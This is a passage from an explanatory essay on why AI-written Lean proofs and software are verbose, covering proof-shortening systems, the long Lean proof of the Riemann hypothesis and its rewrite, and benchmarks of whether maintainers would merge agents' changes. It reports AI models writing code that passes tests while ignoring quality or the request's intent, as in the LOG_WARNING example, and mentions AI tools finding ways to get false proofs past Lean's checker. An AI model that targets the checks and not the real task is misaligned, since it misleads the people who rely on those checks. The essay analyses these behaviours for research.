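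They compared their system with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which they instructed to do the same kind of reorganisation. An AI judge scored the results on structure, the quality of the lemma statements, the choice of tactics, reuse and readability. On 12 proofs from the 2025 Putnam competition, their system averaged 4.27 and Claude Code 3.96, although their system removed fewer words (4.5% against 8.3%). On 96 PutnamBench proofs, their system scored higher and also removed more words.

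This shows that the judge's quality ratings can diverge from length, but it is weaker evidence about human readers. When Fu and colleagues had people review 28 of the problems, the reviewers preferred the same version as the judge 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. But they used the same scoring guide as the judge, and it rewards useful lemmas, which the system is designed to produce. A more direct test would ask people to explain a proof's main idea or adapt the proof to a related theorem, and compare how well they do with the original and with the shortened and reorganised versions.

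### Rewarding brevity in the prover itself

Simplifying finished proofs doesn't change how the prover generates them. The alternative is to reward shorter proofs while the prover is learning to prove theorems, as AlphaProof does by penalizing each tactic.

Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, built a small open prover along similar lines. Its reward is minus the depth of the proof, which is the number of steps in the proof's longest branch. They also wrote a program that tries deleting each step and checks whether the rest still proves the theorem. After every successful deletion it starts again, because removing one step can make another removable. In a typical run, the program simplified 59% of the proofs that had more than one step.

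That is a high figure for a prover rewarded for brevity. It is probably because the prover learns from every proof it finds, including roundabout ones, and a search can easily find a proof with an idle step before the clean version. As with AlphaProof, extra steps in the shorter branches also go unpenalised. Kripner and Straka therefore delete idle steps both from the proofs the prover learns from and from the finished proofs that people will read. They don't compare their prover with one that has no reward for brevity, so the proofs might have been worse without that reward.

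*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) experimented with rewarding individual steps, partly by comparing the number of goals left to prove before and after each one. This could discourage steps that do nothing, but it could also undervalue a rewriting step that makes the goals much easier without reducing their number. Kim and Yun's step-by-step scores avoid that mistake, but they also reward steps that do nothing if the proof is accepted.

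Shortened proofs can also be used to train a new prover. Gu and colleagues trained one copy of their general Lean model on proofs from Goedel-Prover-V2, which averaged 147 tokens, and another on ProofOptimizer's versions of the same proofs, which averaged 85. The second copy did about 2% better on miniF2F. The gain is small and the experiment is preliminary, but the result suggests that a prover can learn from concise proofs without becoming less capable. Gu and colleagues report only the accuracy of the two copies, not the lengths of their proofs, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on concise proofs makes a prover write shorter ones.

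## The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It is about four thousand times as long as the longest proof that Gu and colleagues shortened, which had 4,357 lines.

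The Riemann hypothesis states that all points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, have a real part of ½. Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes a similar statement about related functions called Dirichlet *L*-functions.

Alpöge published 175,187 Lean files but no paper explaining the argument. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* counts 17,374,215 lines in them, about seven times as many as in mathlib. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 20 months to finish. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the files contained any comments.

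### A day of checking

Nobody had to read the proof to check it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it the next day on four grounds. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted every step.

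The third check matters because neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote mathlib's version of the statement, so they could not have proved something easier by mistake.

The proof could be checked quickly despite its length. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the checker nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Compiling the files took longer, about 21 hours on a powerful cloud server. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks and found that the results depend on 1,484,729 definitions and proved statements, many of which Lean generates automatically, and on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

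### What took up the space

Jay reports that a community project called rh-trim traced the proof's structure and found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including a lot of established mathematics that mathlib had never covered. Any Lean proof along these lines would need some of that theory, so it would also be long.

The proof didn't have to be this long. If the 6.6% is a share of lines, the final argument alone took up about 1.1 million lines, 15 times the length of a later version of the entire proof, including the groundwork.

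Some of the excess was repetition between files. The average file had only about 99 lines, and Jay describes redundant steps several files apart, which someone working through one file at a time wouldn't notice.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The rh-trim project first tried to delete dead code, which the final theorems don't depend on. Its tools could remove at most about 8% of the proof, and the reduced version never compiled. A wider community effort had cut the total by about a fifth by 26 November (Dehaye, 2026, *News from the front lines of AI disruption*).

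The day before, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, had posted a complete rewrite that he made with colleagues and Claude. It has a compact edition, which he wanted to be as short as possible, and a readable edition, which has a clearer structure and plenty of notes for human readers.

| Version | Date | Lines, including comments and blanks | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 November | 17.5 million | 100% |
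| After community trimming | 26 November | 13.7 million | 78% |
| Readable edition | 25 November | 478,000 | 2.7% |
| Compact edition | 25 November | 113,000 | 0.6% |

(Dehaye's count of the original, which the table uses, is slightly higher than the treemap's.)

The usual figures for the two editions, 300,000 and 76,000 lines, leave out comments and blank lines. Jay's figure of a 99.56% reduction compares the compact edition's code alone with every line of the original, including comments and blank lines. When all lines are counted in both, the compact edition is still about 150 times shorter than the original.

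Rubinstein checked the compact edition too. It proves the same five theorems, stated in the same words, and six checkers accepted it after a run of about five hours. An ordinary machine with 12 processor cores can build it in an hour or two.

Anthropic's resources may not have been essential to shortening the proof. A developer who posts as jychang had been working on a short version using a single agent and a rival model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on a $100 subscription. By jychang's estimate, about 70% of the proof was done in 35,000 lines when Sernau's version appeared. If the rest had been as concise, the total would have been around 50,000 lines, but the work was unfinished, and the last 30% of a proof can easily be the hardest.

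### Why restructuring worked better than deletion

Deleting dead code achieved little because there was so little of it. In the treemap's analysis, every file except the main one is imported by at least one other file, although a step that is used can still be redundant.

Suppose ten files each prove a version of the same fact in 50 lines, and a later theorem uses each version. That makes 500 lines, and a tool that looks for dead code can't remove any of them. Someone who notices the pattern can prove one general lemma in 60 lines and derive each version from it in two lines, for a total of 80.

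The little Sernau said about his method is consistent with this. He unrolled the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then rolled the definitions back up. This let him simplify across the boundaries between files. ProofOptimizer, which shortened long proofs one lemma at a time, could not have done the same.

Software research has an older version of the idea. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, describes his doctoral work from the 1980s on getting a computer to understand programs. His system searched a program for familiar patterns and replaced each one with a call to a named routine. He points out that a pattern may be visible only after some existing names are expanded, so the search may need to expand the program before condensing it again. He also suggests that an AI makes its proofs longer and harder to follow when it doesn't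 introduce definitions that would let it state a repeated argument once.

The unrolling has to be selective. Aryal found mathlib proofs with hundreds of nested intermediate claims that would grow by a factor of 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁴⁵⁰ if someone replaced every claim with its own proof.

Some of the reduction came from new mathematics instead of reorganisation. Sernau said that parts of the proof needed completely different arguments, which let him drop everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a separate problem in number theory. He didn't say how much of the saving came from such changes, so the 150-fold reduction doesn't show how much of the original proof was padding. A roundabout argument is also convoluted, even if it repeats nothing, but finding a better argument is harder than reorganising an existing one.

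After Sernau's rewriting, progress nearly stopped. The readable edition replaced the trimmed original in the community's shared repository, and by the morning of 27 November contributors had merged more than 2,000 further changes. Dehaye reports that the edition grew slightly over that time, from 477,927 lines to 480,238. The number of declarations that the final theorem depends on fell by only 1.5%.

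Dehaye thinks the effort was stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a much better solution exists. The ten-file example shows how this can happen. A contributor who adds the 60-line lemma and replaces one 50-line proof with a two-line use of it has made the project 12 lines longer. The project becomes shorter than it was only after the second replacement. A reviewer who accepts only changes that shorten the proof would reject the first replacement, much as tie-breaking by length can block progress in genetic programming. Dehaye had a candidate for a larger step, the Giambelli identity from combinatorics, but admitted that it wouldn't shorten the proof by itself.

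Dehaye may be drawing too strong a conclusion from two days of work. The readable edition was not an attempt at the shortest proof, and adding explanations or fixing names will not reduce its line count. He had also been building a rival short proof when Sernau's appeared, and his figures come from one of his own AI agents.

### Why the original was so long

Anthropic has not published the reward it used to train Claude for work of this kind, so nobody outside the company can say whether that reward took length into account. The evidence therefore doesn't support using this proof as an example of what happens when a model's reward depends only on whether its answer is judged correct.

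Alpöge also wasn't trying to be brief. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke. The article puts the real figure at 60,000. Alpöge explained that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he had decided to "lengthmaxx" the Lean version, and added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". He wrote this jokingly, so it is hard to tell how much of the length was deliberate, but his finding big numbers funny is enough to explain quite a lot of it.

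Five days after the release, Claude was given different instructions and wrote a proof less than a hundredth as long as the original. Claude was therefore capable of a much shorter proof, though the original's length may still reflect what it tends to write when nobody asks for brevity. The way the work was organised may also have added length. If many agents wrote files in parallel without looking at each other's lemmas, they would have repeated one another regardless of the reward they were trained on.

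The case shows that a checker will accept a correct proof of almost any length, even if more than 99% of its lines are unnecessary.

### OpenAI's October release

A larger collection that OpenAI had released six weeks earlier, on 6 October, provides better evidence about typical AI-written proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes its 722 manuscripts, which claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems across 17 branches of mathematics. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model. Of the 372 results, OpenAI described 63% as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

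The accompanying Lean library, with 26 million lines in 524 projects, is longer than Alpöge's proof, but it covers hundreds of results instead of one. Aryal's sample came from this library.

A December 2026 paper examines how well other people could build on these proofs. It introduces a measure called compression debt, which is high when a proof's whole argument is written out in one place and low when the argument is split into named lemmas that later work can use. Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), which summarizes the paper, was written by an AI that publishes without human supervision, so its account needs more caution than the researchers' own.

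By that account, the researchers compared 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects and with 156,127 theorems in mathlib. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were roughly 20 times as long and had far higher compression debt. All groups, including the agents, were less likely to build on a theorem with high compression debt, so the agents tended to avoid using the kind of proof they write. Among theorems of the same length, those the agents built on had about as much debt as those people built on.

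The link between debt and reuse is a correlation, and part of it may have a harmless explanation. The last theorem in a project often has the longest proof, and there are no later proofs that could use the theorem.

The twentyfold figure is compatible with Aryal's finding that a typical theorem in OpenAI's library is about as long as one in a human research project. Aryal compared the typical theorem in each project, and most theorems in a project are small lemmas, whereas the newer paper compares main theorems. Both results would follow if the lemmas had proofs of normal length and the main theorem had a very long one.

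Language models don't always write long proofs, either. Aryal mentions that in 2021 the first language-model prover for Lean found proofs shorter than mathlib's for more than a third of the theorems it proved. But those theorems already had human proofs and were presumably much easier than open problems.

### Is it the author or the purpose?

A proof of a single hard theorem has a different purpose from a reference library like mathlib, so it might look different whoever wrote it. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) tests this to some extent by comparing four AI-written Lean libraries with mathlib and two other libraries in which people review every contribution. It leaves out projects aimed at a single theorem.

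| Library | Written by | Intermediate claims per theorem | Text in declarations used exactly once | Private declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 0.21 | 31% | 1.1% |
| CSLib | People | 0.31 | 36% | 4.1% |
| PhysLib | People | 0.64 | 43% | 3.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 37% | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 42% | 14.0% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 51% | 18.7% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 61% | 37.1% |

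Every AI-written library has more intermediate claims inside its proofs, per theorem, than any human-written library, and other theorems cannot use these claims. The typical proof is also longer in the AI-written libraries, at 22 to 49 tokens compared with 10 to 17 in the human-written ones. The two groups overlap on reuse, since the human-written PhysLib has a larger share of text that serves only one purpose than the AI-written FormalFrontier or Tau Ceti does.

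Mathlib's community also keeps an archive of one-off proofs outside the main library. These have 0.89 intermediate claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti and four times as many as mathlib itself. The same people, under the same kind of review, write proofs structured like an AI's when they want only a single result. So a proof's purpose explains some of the difference in structure, and perhaps most of it for the two AI libraries closest to mathlib.

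Marking a lemma private prevents every other file from using it, so anyone who needs the same fact elsewhere has to prove it again. Only 3.3% of the archive's declarations are private, which is close to the share in the human libraries and far below the share in the AI ones. CSLib Frontier's share is more than four times CSLib's, even though it builds on CSLib and covers the same subject.

A model's purpose in writing a proof is hard to separate from its reward. A model rewarded for proving one theorem at a time is in the position of someone writing a one-off proof, because it gets no reward for a lemma that would help with a different theorem later. That would fit the results, but Asher and Pellegrino have only seven libraries and no information about how developers trained the models, so they don't estimate the effect of authorship. The number of intermediate claims per theorem also depends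 heavily on subject matter, varying by a factor of 17 between mathlib's own areas.

The paper on compression debt suggests that age explains little of the extra length of AI-written libraries, although people have had less time to tidy them. Barlark reports that review and maintenance shorten human proofs by only a few per cent over several years. Sernau shortened the proof far more in under a week, but he rebuilt all of it, which maintainers don't normally do.

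### Does anyone need to understand a correct proof?

All this matters only if people have some use for a proof beyond knowing that it exists, and in one respect Lean users don't. Asher and Pellegrino compare a theorem to a function in a program, since later code depends only on the theorem's statement and not on its proof. Anyone using the Riemann hypothesis in Lean gets the same theorem from the 17-million-line proof as from the compact one, though the 17-million-line proof takes much longer to build. Many published results in number theory also assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and they no longer need that assumption, whether or not anyone reads the proof.

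*Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, discusses Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin's proposal for "merely true", a separate library of statements that would spare mathlib's overstretched reviewers from handling AI-written contributions. In an online discussion in February (Myers, Yang and Buzzard, 2026), Andrew Yang asked what value a complete proof had if nobody could read or maintain it, unless people had doubted the statement. Kevin Buzzard replied that mathlib is about finding the right abstractions, but that this might not matter if the goal was just to get AI to prove new theorems in every field.

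The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, take the opposite view and regard OpenAI's release as pollution, because the proofs cost almost nothing to produce but take a great deal of scarce human attention to absorb. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to accept a theorem through a social process of reading its proof, criticising it, generalising it and using its ideas. They make three main objections to the release.

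They first ask who checks the definitions. In what is now called Euler's formula, Euler claimed that the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, is always 2, as it is for a cube (8 − 12 + 6). But the total is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Euler hadn't thought to exclude such shapes, and mathematicians took another century to work out the right definition. An AI that writes its own definitions could get one wrong and give a valid proof of a different theorem from the one intended.

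The Lean code in OpenAI's release doesn't always match the papers. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a count by the Xena Project, a blog about Lean, which found that of 290 theorems released with Lean code, about 38 had code that doesn't state the paper's main result. In one paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, the main theorem in the code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code stated the main result, but a reader who saw the Lean files might well have assumed that it did.

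The objection is much weaker against the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because people had settled the statement in advance. In a paper dated 18 November, two days before Alpöge's release, DeMillo and Lipton predicted that for truly interesting theorems, the process of refining definitions would never end with a formal checker's approval.

They next object that the checkers are also software and have bugs. In the summer of 2026, AI tools found several ways to get false proofs past Lean. One of these proofs was a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Nanoda, the independent checker, also missed the error. If a false theorem got into a shared library, it could be used to prove anything.

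By November, Lean's developers had an answer in con-leche, a checker that comes with its own proof of correctness. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that the bugs persuaded him to write it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, the correctness proof shows that con-leche cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Breitner adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. One can still doubt the hardware or set theory, but human referees make mistakes far more often, so these doubts are a poor reason to prefer a proof that only people have checked.

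DeMillo and Lipton's last objection is the serious one, because they grant that the proof is correct and question whether it is useful. They argue that a machine-checked proof no one can read conveys only one bit of information: verified or not verified. In their view, a proof is valuable for the techniques that people can apply to other problems. They compare knowing only whether a proof was verified to knowing the trillionth digit of π.

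This underrates the value of knowing only that a statement is true, at least when so many others depend on it. DeMillo and Lipton correctly reply that nobody systematically goes through the literature removing "if" clauses, and that an interesting conditional theorem was valid all along. But someone who needs the theorem's conclusion without the condition is better off than before.

Their argument about techniques is stronger. Henry Cohn makes a similar case in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. He argues that people who lack understanding can't work out which questions to ask, so the answers can't be separated from the explanations. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) was far more enthusiastic about OpenAI's results, but he also expects their uses to come from mathematicians who understand the new ideas in them. The alternative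 he sees is to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI models.

Convoluted proofs would still do harm under that alternative. If Barlark's account is right, AI agents also avoid building on proofs with high compression debt. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia et al., 2026) characterises human mathematics by how well nested definitions, lemmas and theorems compress it. Letovsky notes that in this theory such compression also makes future proofs easier to find, which would help a machine as much as a person. A proof with good lemmas might then be worth more than one without any, even if only the second is readable.

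DeMillo and Lipton also assume that an unreadable proof stays unreadable, and call it a dead end, but their own examples count against this. Mathematicians honoured Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg for an elementary proof of the prime number theorem half a century after it was first proved, so a first proof needn't discourage a better one. It may still discourage some people from looking, which is Tao's worry about mass releases of undigested solutions. Dehaye and jychang both kept looking for a shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis after the first appeared, and were frustrated only when Anthropic found one first.

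People had also begun to work backwards from the Lean files to an explanation. By 22 November, Rubinstein had used three AI systems to help write a 265-page draft guide to the argument for the zeta function. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 simpler claims in the language of classical number theory, none of which it fully proves. When Sernau posted his two editions three days later, he warned that no mathematician had yet read either from beginning to end.

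## Code that passes its tests but would not be merged

Developers have to read a program's code to maintain it, whereas people can use a theorem without reading its proof. If the same calculation appears in four places, a developer who corrects it has to find all four. In large software projects, experienced developers called maintainers therefore review each proposed change before merging it into the project's official code, and they often reject changes that work.

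### How tests become a reward

A software test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, the model gets the code as it was before a developer fixed a fault, along with a description of the fault. Its fix must pass tests that failed on the old code, which shows that the fault is gone, and tests that the old code already passed, which shows that nothing else has broken.

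Developers train models on similar problems. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), running the code gives the most faithful reward whenever compilers or tests are available. But neither set of tests measures whether a change duplicates existing code, leaves stray files, lacks documentation or ignores the project's conventions.

Few companies publish the rewards they use. An exception is Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which describes a coding model from the company behind the coding agent Devin. Its reward is

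*R* = *S* − *λC*

where *S* is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise, *C* is what the attempt cost, and *λ* depends on how much effort the user has asked for. The penalty covers the work of making the change, not the state of the project afterwards. Copying a calculation can even be cheaper than searching a large project for a function that already does it. Still, there is no sign that the penalty made SWE-2 careless. At medium effort it cost 81% less per task than its predecessor and scored higher on a benchmark that includes code quality, though it also started from a much larger model.

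### One function, written twice

METR's *Research Update* (2025), from a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, includes a good example. The task was to add a function to stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, that cuts a piece out of a text by counting visible characters. (A computer may store one emoji as several characters.) The library already had a function for counting them. In condensed form, the human developer's version is:

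```
slice(text, start, end):
    if text is empty: return nothing
    n = numGraphemeClusters(text)
    if start < 0: start = max(start + n, 0)
    if end < 0: end = max(end + n, 0)
    if start >= n or start >= end: return nothing
    if end > n: end = n
    go through text, collecting characters start to end - 1
```

An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote this:

```
slice(text, start, end):
    if text is not a string: report an error
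    if start is not a whole number: report an error
    if end is not a whole number: report an error
    breaks = findAllBreaks(text)
    n = (number of breaks) + 1
    if n = 0: return nothing
    if start < 0:
        start = n + start
        if start < 0: start = 0
    if end < 0:
        end = n + end
        if end < 0: end = 0
    if start >= end or start >= n: return nothing
    if end > n: end = n
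    if start = 0: first = 0
    otherwise: first = breaks[start - 1]
    if end = n: return text from first onwards
    return text from first to breaks[end - 1]

findAllBreaks(text):
    breaks = empty list
    if text is empty: return breaks
    go through text, adding each break to breaks
    return breaks
```

Both versions pass the same 26 test cases. But the agent wrote its own counting routine instead of using the library's, and METR considers the agent's type checks redundant. The line that checks whether *n* is 0 has no effect, because *n* is always at least 1. The agent's version is neater in one way, since it cuts the piece out in one go while the human version assembles it character by character. METR estimated that it would take someone 15 minutes to make the agent's whole submission fit to merge, including adding the missing tests and documentation.

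### What reviewers thought of working code

That function was one of 18 tasks in METR's study, 15 from stdlib-js and three from a Python testing library called Hypothesis. They had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge:

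| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from the first row, the changes that passed had about as many problems as those that failed. This is consistent with passing tests and writing mergeable code being largely separate skills, but four changes are far too few to establish that. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of the two projects, both of which have unusually high standards.

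A larger study by METR (2026) fixed some of these weaknesses. Four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if 58% of a model's changes pass the tests and maintainers would merge 23%, the adjusted merge rate is 34%.

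On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed. Their main reasons were poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the problem. So some of the changes that passed were wrong, and others were correct but badly written. Code quality was a much more common reason for rejecting changes from GPT-5 than changes from Anthropic's models. Most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality.

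METR helped the models by deleting leftover debugging files before the review and telling maintainers not to expect tests. But the models were also at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR doesn't regard the result as evidence of a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models do better. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives agents 100 tasks from 12 projects. It reports the share of attempts that pass all the correctness tests, and the share that also pass checks for bloat, fit with the project and quality relative to an expert's solution.

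| Model | Correct | Correct and good quality | Share of correct attempts that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 36.8% | 27.4% | 74% |

Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 perform equally well on the tests and differ only in the second column. GPT-5.6 Terra solved far fewer tasks, but three-quarters of its correct solutions were also good, so quality doesn't simply follow from ability. Two language models judged quality, and Snorkel AI calibrated them against human reviewers. It counted any score above 2 out of 5 as good, which is a low bar.

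### FrontierCode

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a benchmark that Cognition built to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's change. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks and grading criteria for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The criteria use several kinds of check:

| What it measures | How |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Hidden tests |
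| Formatting, and damage to other code | The project's own automatic checks |
| Whether the model's own tests are useful | They must fail on the original, faulty code |
| Scope | Limits on which files and how many lines may change |
| Readability and fit with the project | A language model reviews the change against written criteria |

Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would insist on them. A change that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets.

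One task was to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text as with the correct version, so testing the program's output could not reveal the difference. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. The maintainer had already decided that this fault would block a merge.

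Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the second version in October, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. This version puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a fault everywhere it occurs even when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, compared with 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Anthropic's figures, reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Fable 5.2 scored lower at its maximum effort setting, which uses the most computing, than at the one below.

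The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. Since no change can score more than 100%, Fable 5.2 must have cleared all the blockers in at least 49.1% of its attempts. It also lost points for plain errors, so the score doesn't measure how much working code was badly written. The standard is probably stricter than everyday practice. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, partly because reviewers kept finding overlooked cases in the originals.

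Cognition also sells models that its benchmark ranks, so it could tune them to the benchmark's tasks. It trained one of them, SWE-2, from Kimi K3. SWE-2 scored 50.0% on an earlier version of the benchmark and 23.9% on the new one, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. SWE-2's lead stayed at about six points, so what it had learned carried over to the new tasks.

### Tests that reject working code

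Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI explains that developers write the tests in a proposed change to confirm that particular change, not to define what any valid solution must do. Another task in METR's first study required a function that performs some action on every item in a list, but didn't specify what the function should return. The agent's version returned the list and the human's returned nothing. Both passed because the tests ignored the return value, but a test that checked it could have failed a reasonable solution.

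Estimates of how often tests reject working solutions vary. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the benchmark's remaining error rate at 5–10% after screening by 93 developers, with three people checking each problem. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. It found tests that reject working solutions in 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. METR's maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a change they would have merged. These results are compatible, because a flawed test doesn't reject every working solution, and a maintainer may turn down a working change for other reasons.

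In training, a test like this gives a correct solution the same reward as a wrong one. It could also encourage bloat, because a model that can't see the tests may pass more often if it covers every possible reading of a request. Training then rewards the extra code even though most of it is unnecessary.

Both newer benchmarks try to make their tests more flexible. Lu, Pan and colleagues have a language model adapt the tests to details such as the names a solution uses. Snorkel AI has an agent write new tests for each solution, following an expert's instructions. Snorkel AI first confirms that this method accepts the expert's solution three times out of three and never accepts unchanged code. However, a model might adapt a test to fit a mistake.

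### Agents that build on their own code

Most benchmarks end when a change passes its tests, so the model never has to build on the code it wrote. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models write programs and then extend them several times. In one of the 36 problems, the agent builds a tool for searching Python code, then adds support for two more languages, then for more complex searches, and eventually for three further languages. An agent that writes Python-specific code throughout the first version will have to redo much of it.

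They measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion measures how much of the program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. Each function gets a mass of

complexity × √(number of lines)

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20, and ten functions of nine lines with a complexity of 2. The large function has a mass of 200 and the others 6 each, so erosion is 200/260, or 77%.

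Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Compared with 473 human-written Python projects, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded, and both measures got worse several times faster. The verbosity comparison may be somewhat unfair because the researchers chose the patterns partly from wasteful code that agents had written, though this objection doesn't apply to erosion.

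Of the 15 models, GPT-5.5 wrote both the most correct and the cleanest code, so correctness and cleanliness don't have to conflict. But even GPT-5.5 passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages, and no model completed a whole problem.

These results fit the theory that models neglect what the reward doesn't measure. A coding model whose training task ends when the tests pass gets no reward for work that would help later, just like a prover rewarded for one theorem at a time. If the reward covered a series of extensions to the same code, the model would lose reward when its earlier code made later extensions harder. The study doesn't test the theory, though, because it compares finished models whose rewards are mostly unpublished.

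### Other reasons for poor code

Lack of information that the maintainers have is a weak explanation for why the agent's code didn't fit the projects in METR's first study. Both projects hold their discussions in public, and METR checked that every task was clear without private knowledge. The counting function that the agent duplicated was in the same library. FrontierCode gives models the project's rules on testing and style, and the models still fail many of the criteria.

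Instructions matter more. METR required its agent to include any scripts it used for testing in its submission, which may explain some of the clutter in its changes. But METR also told the agent to run the project's formatting checks, and three of the four changes that passed the tests still had formatting or type errors. In Orlanski and colleagues' experiments, asking for good code reduced initial verbosity by up to about a third, but it did not slow the later decline. It also raised costs by 12% and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points.

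Models also learn from human code, much of which is bad. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human-written changes they reviewed, even though their own projects had already accepted them. Imitating human code probably explains part of the problem, but it can't easily explain why agents' code deteriorates so much faster than people's.

The best way to isolate the reward's effect is to change only the reward, as *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) did. It trained one model with a reward that included code quality and a control model with a reward that left it out. The first model wrote better code by the paper's own measure, and human annotators who compared the two models' answers agreed. Leaving quality out of the reward therefore affects the quality of the code, but this comparison can't show whether training on tests alone makes code worse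 than it was before training or merely fails to improve it.

### Adding quality to the reward

The simplest quality reward uses a linter, a program that looks for suspicious or untidy code. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) combines the share of tests passed with a 0-to-10 score from Pylint, a Python linter that finds problems such as unused variables and code that can never run. A linter that checks only the new code can't detect whether the project already has a function for the same job.

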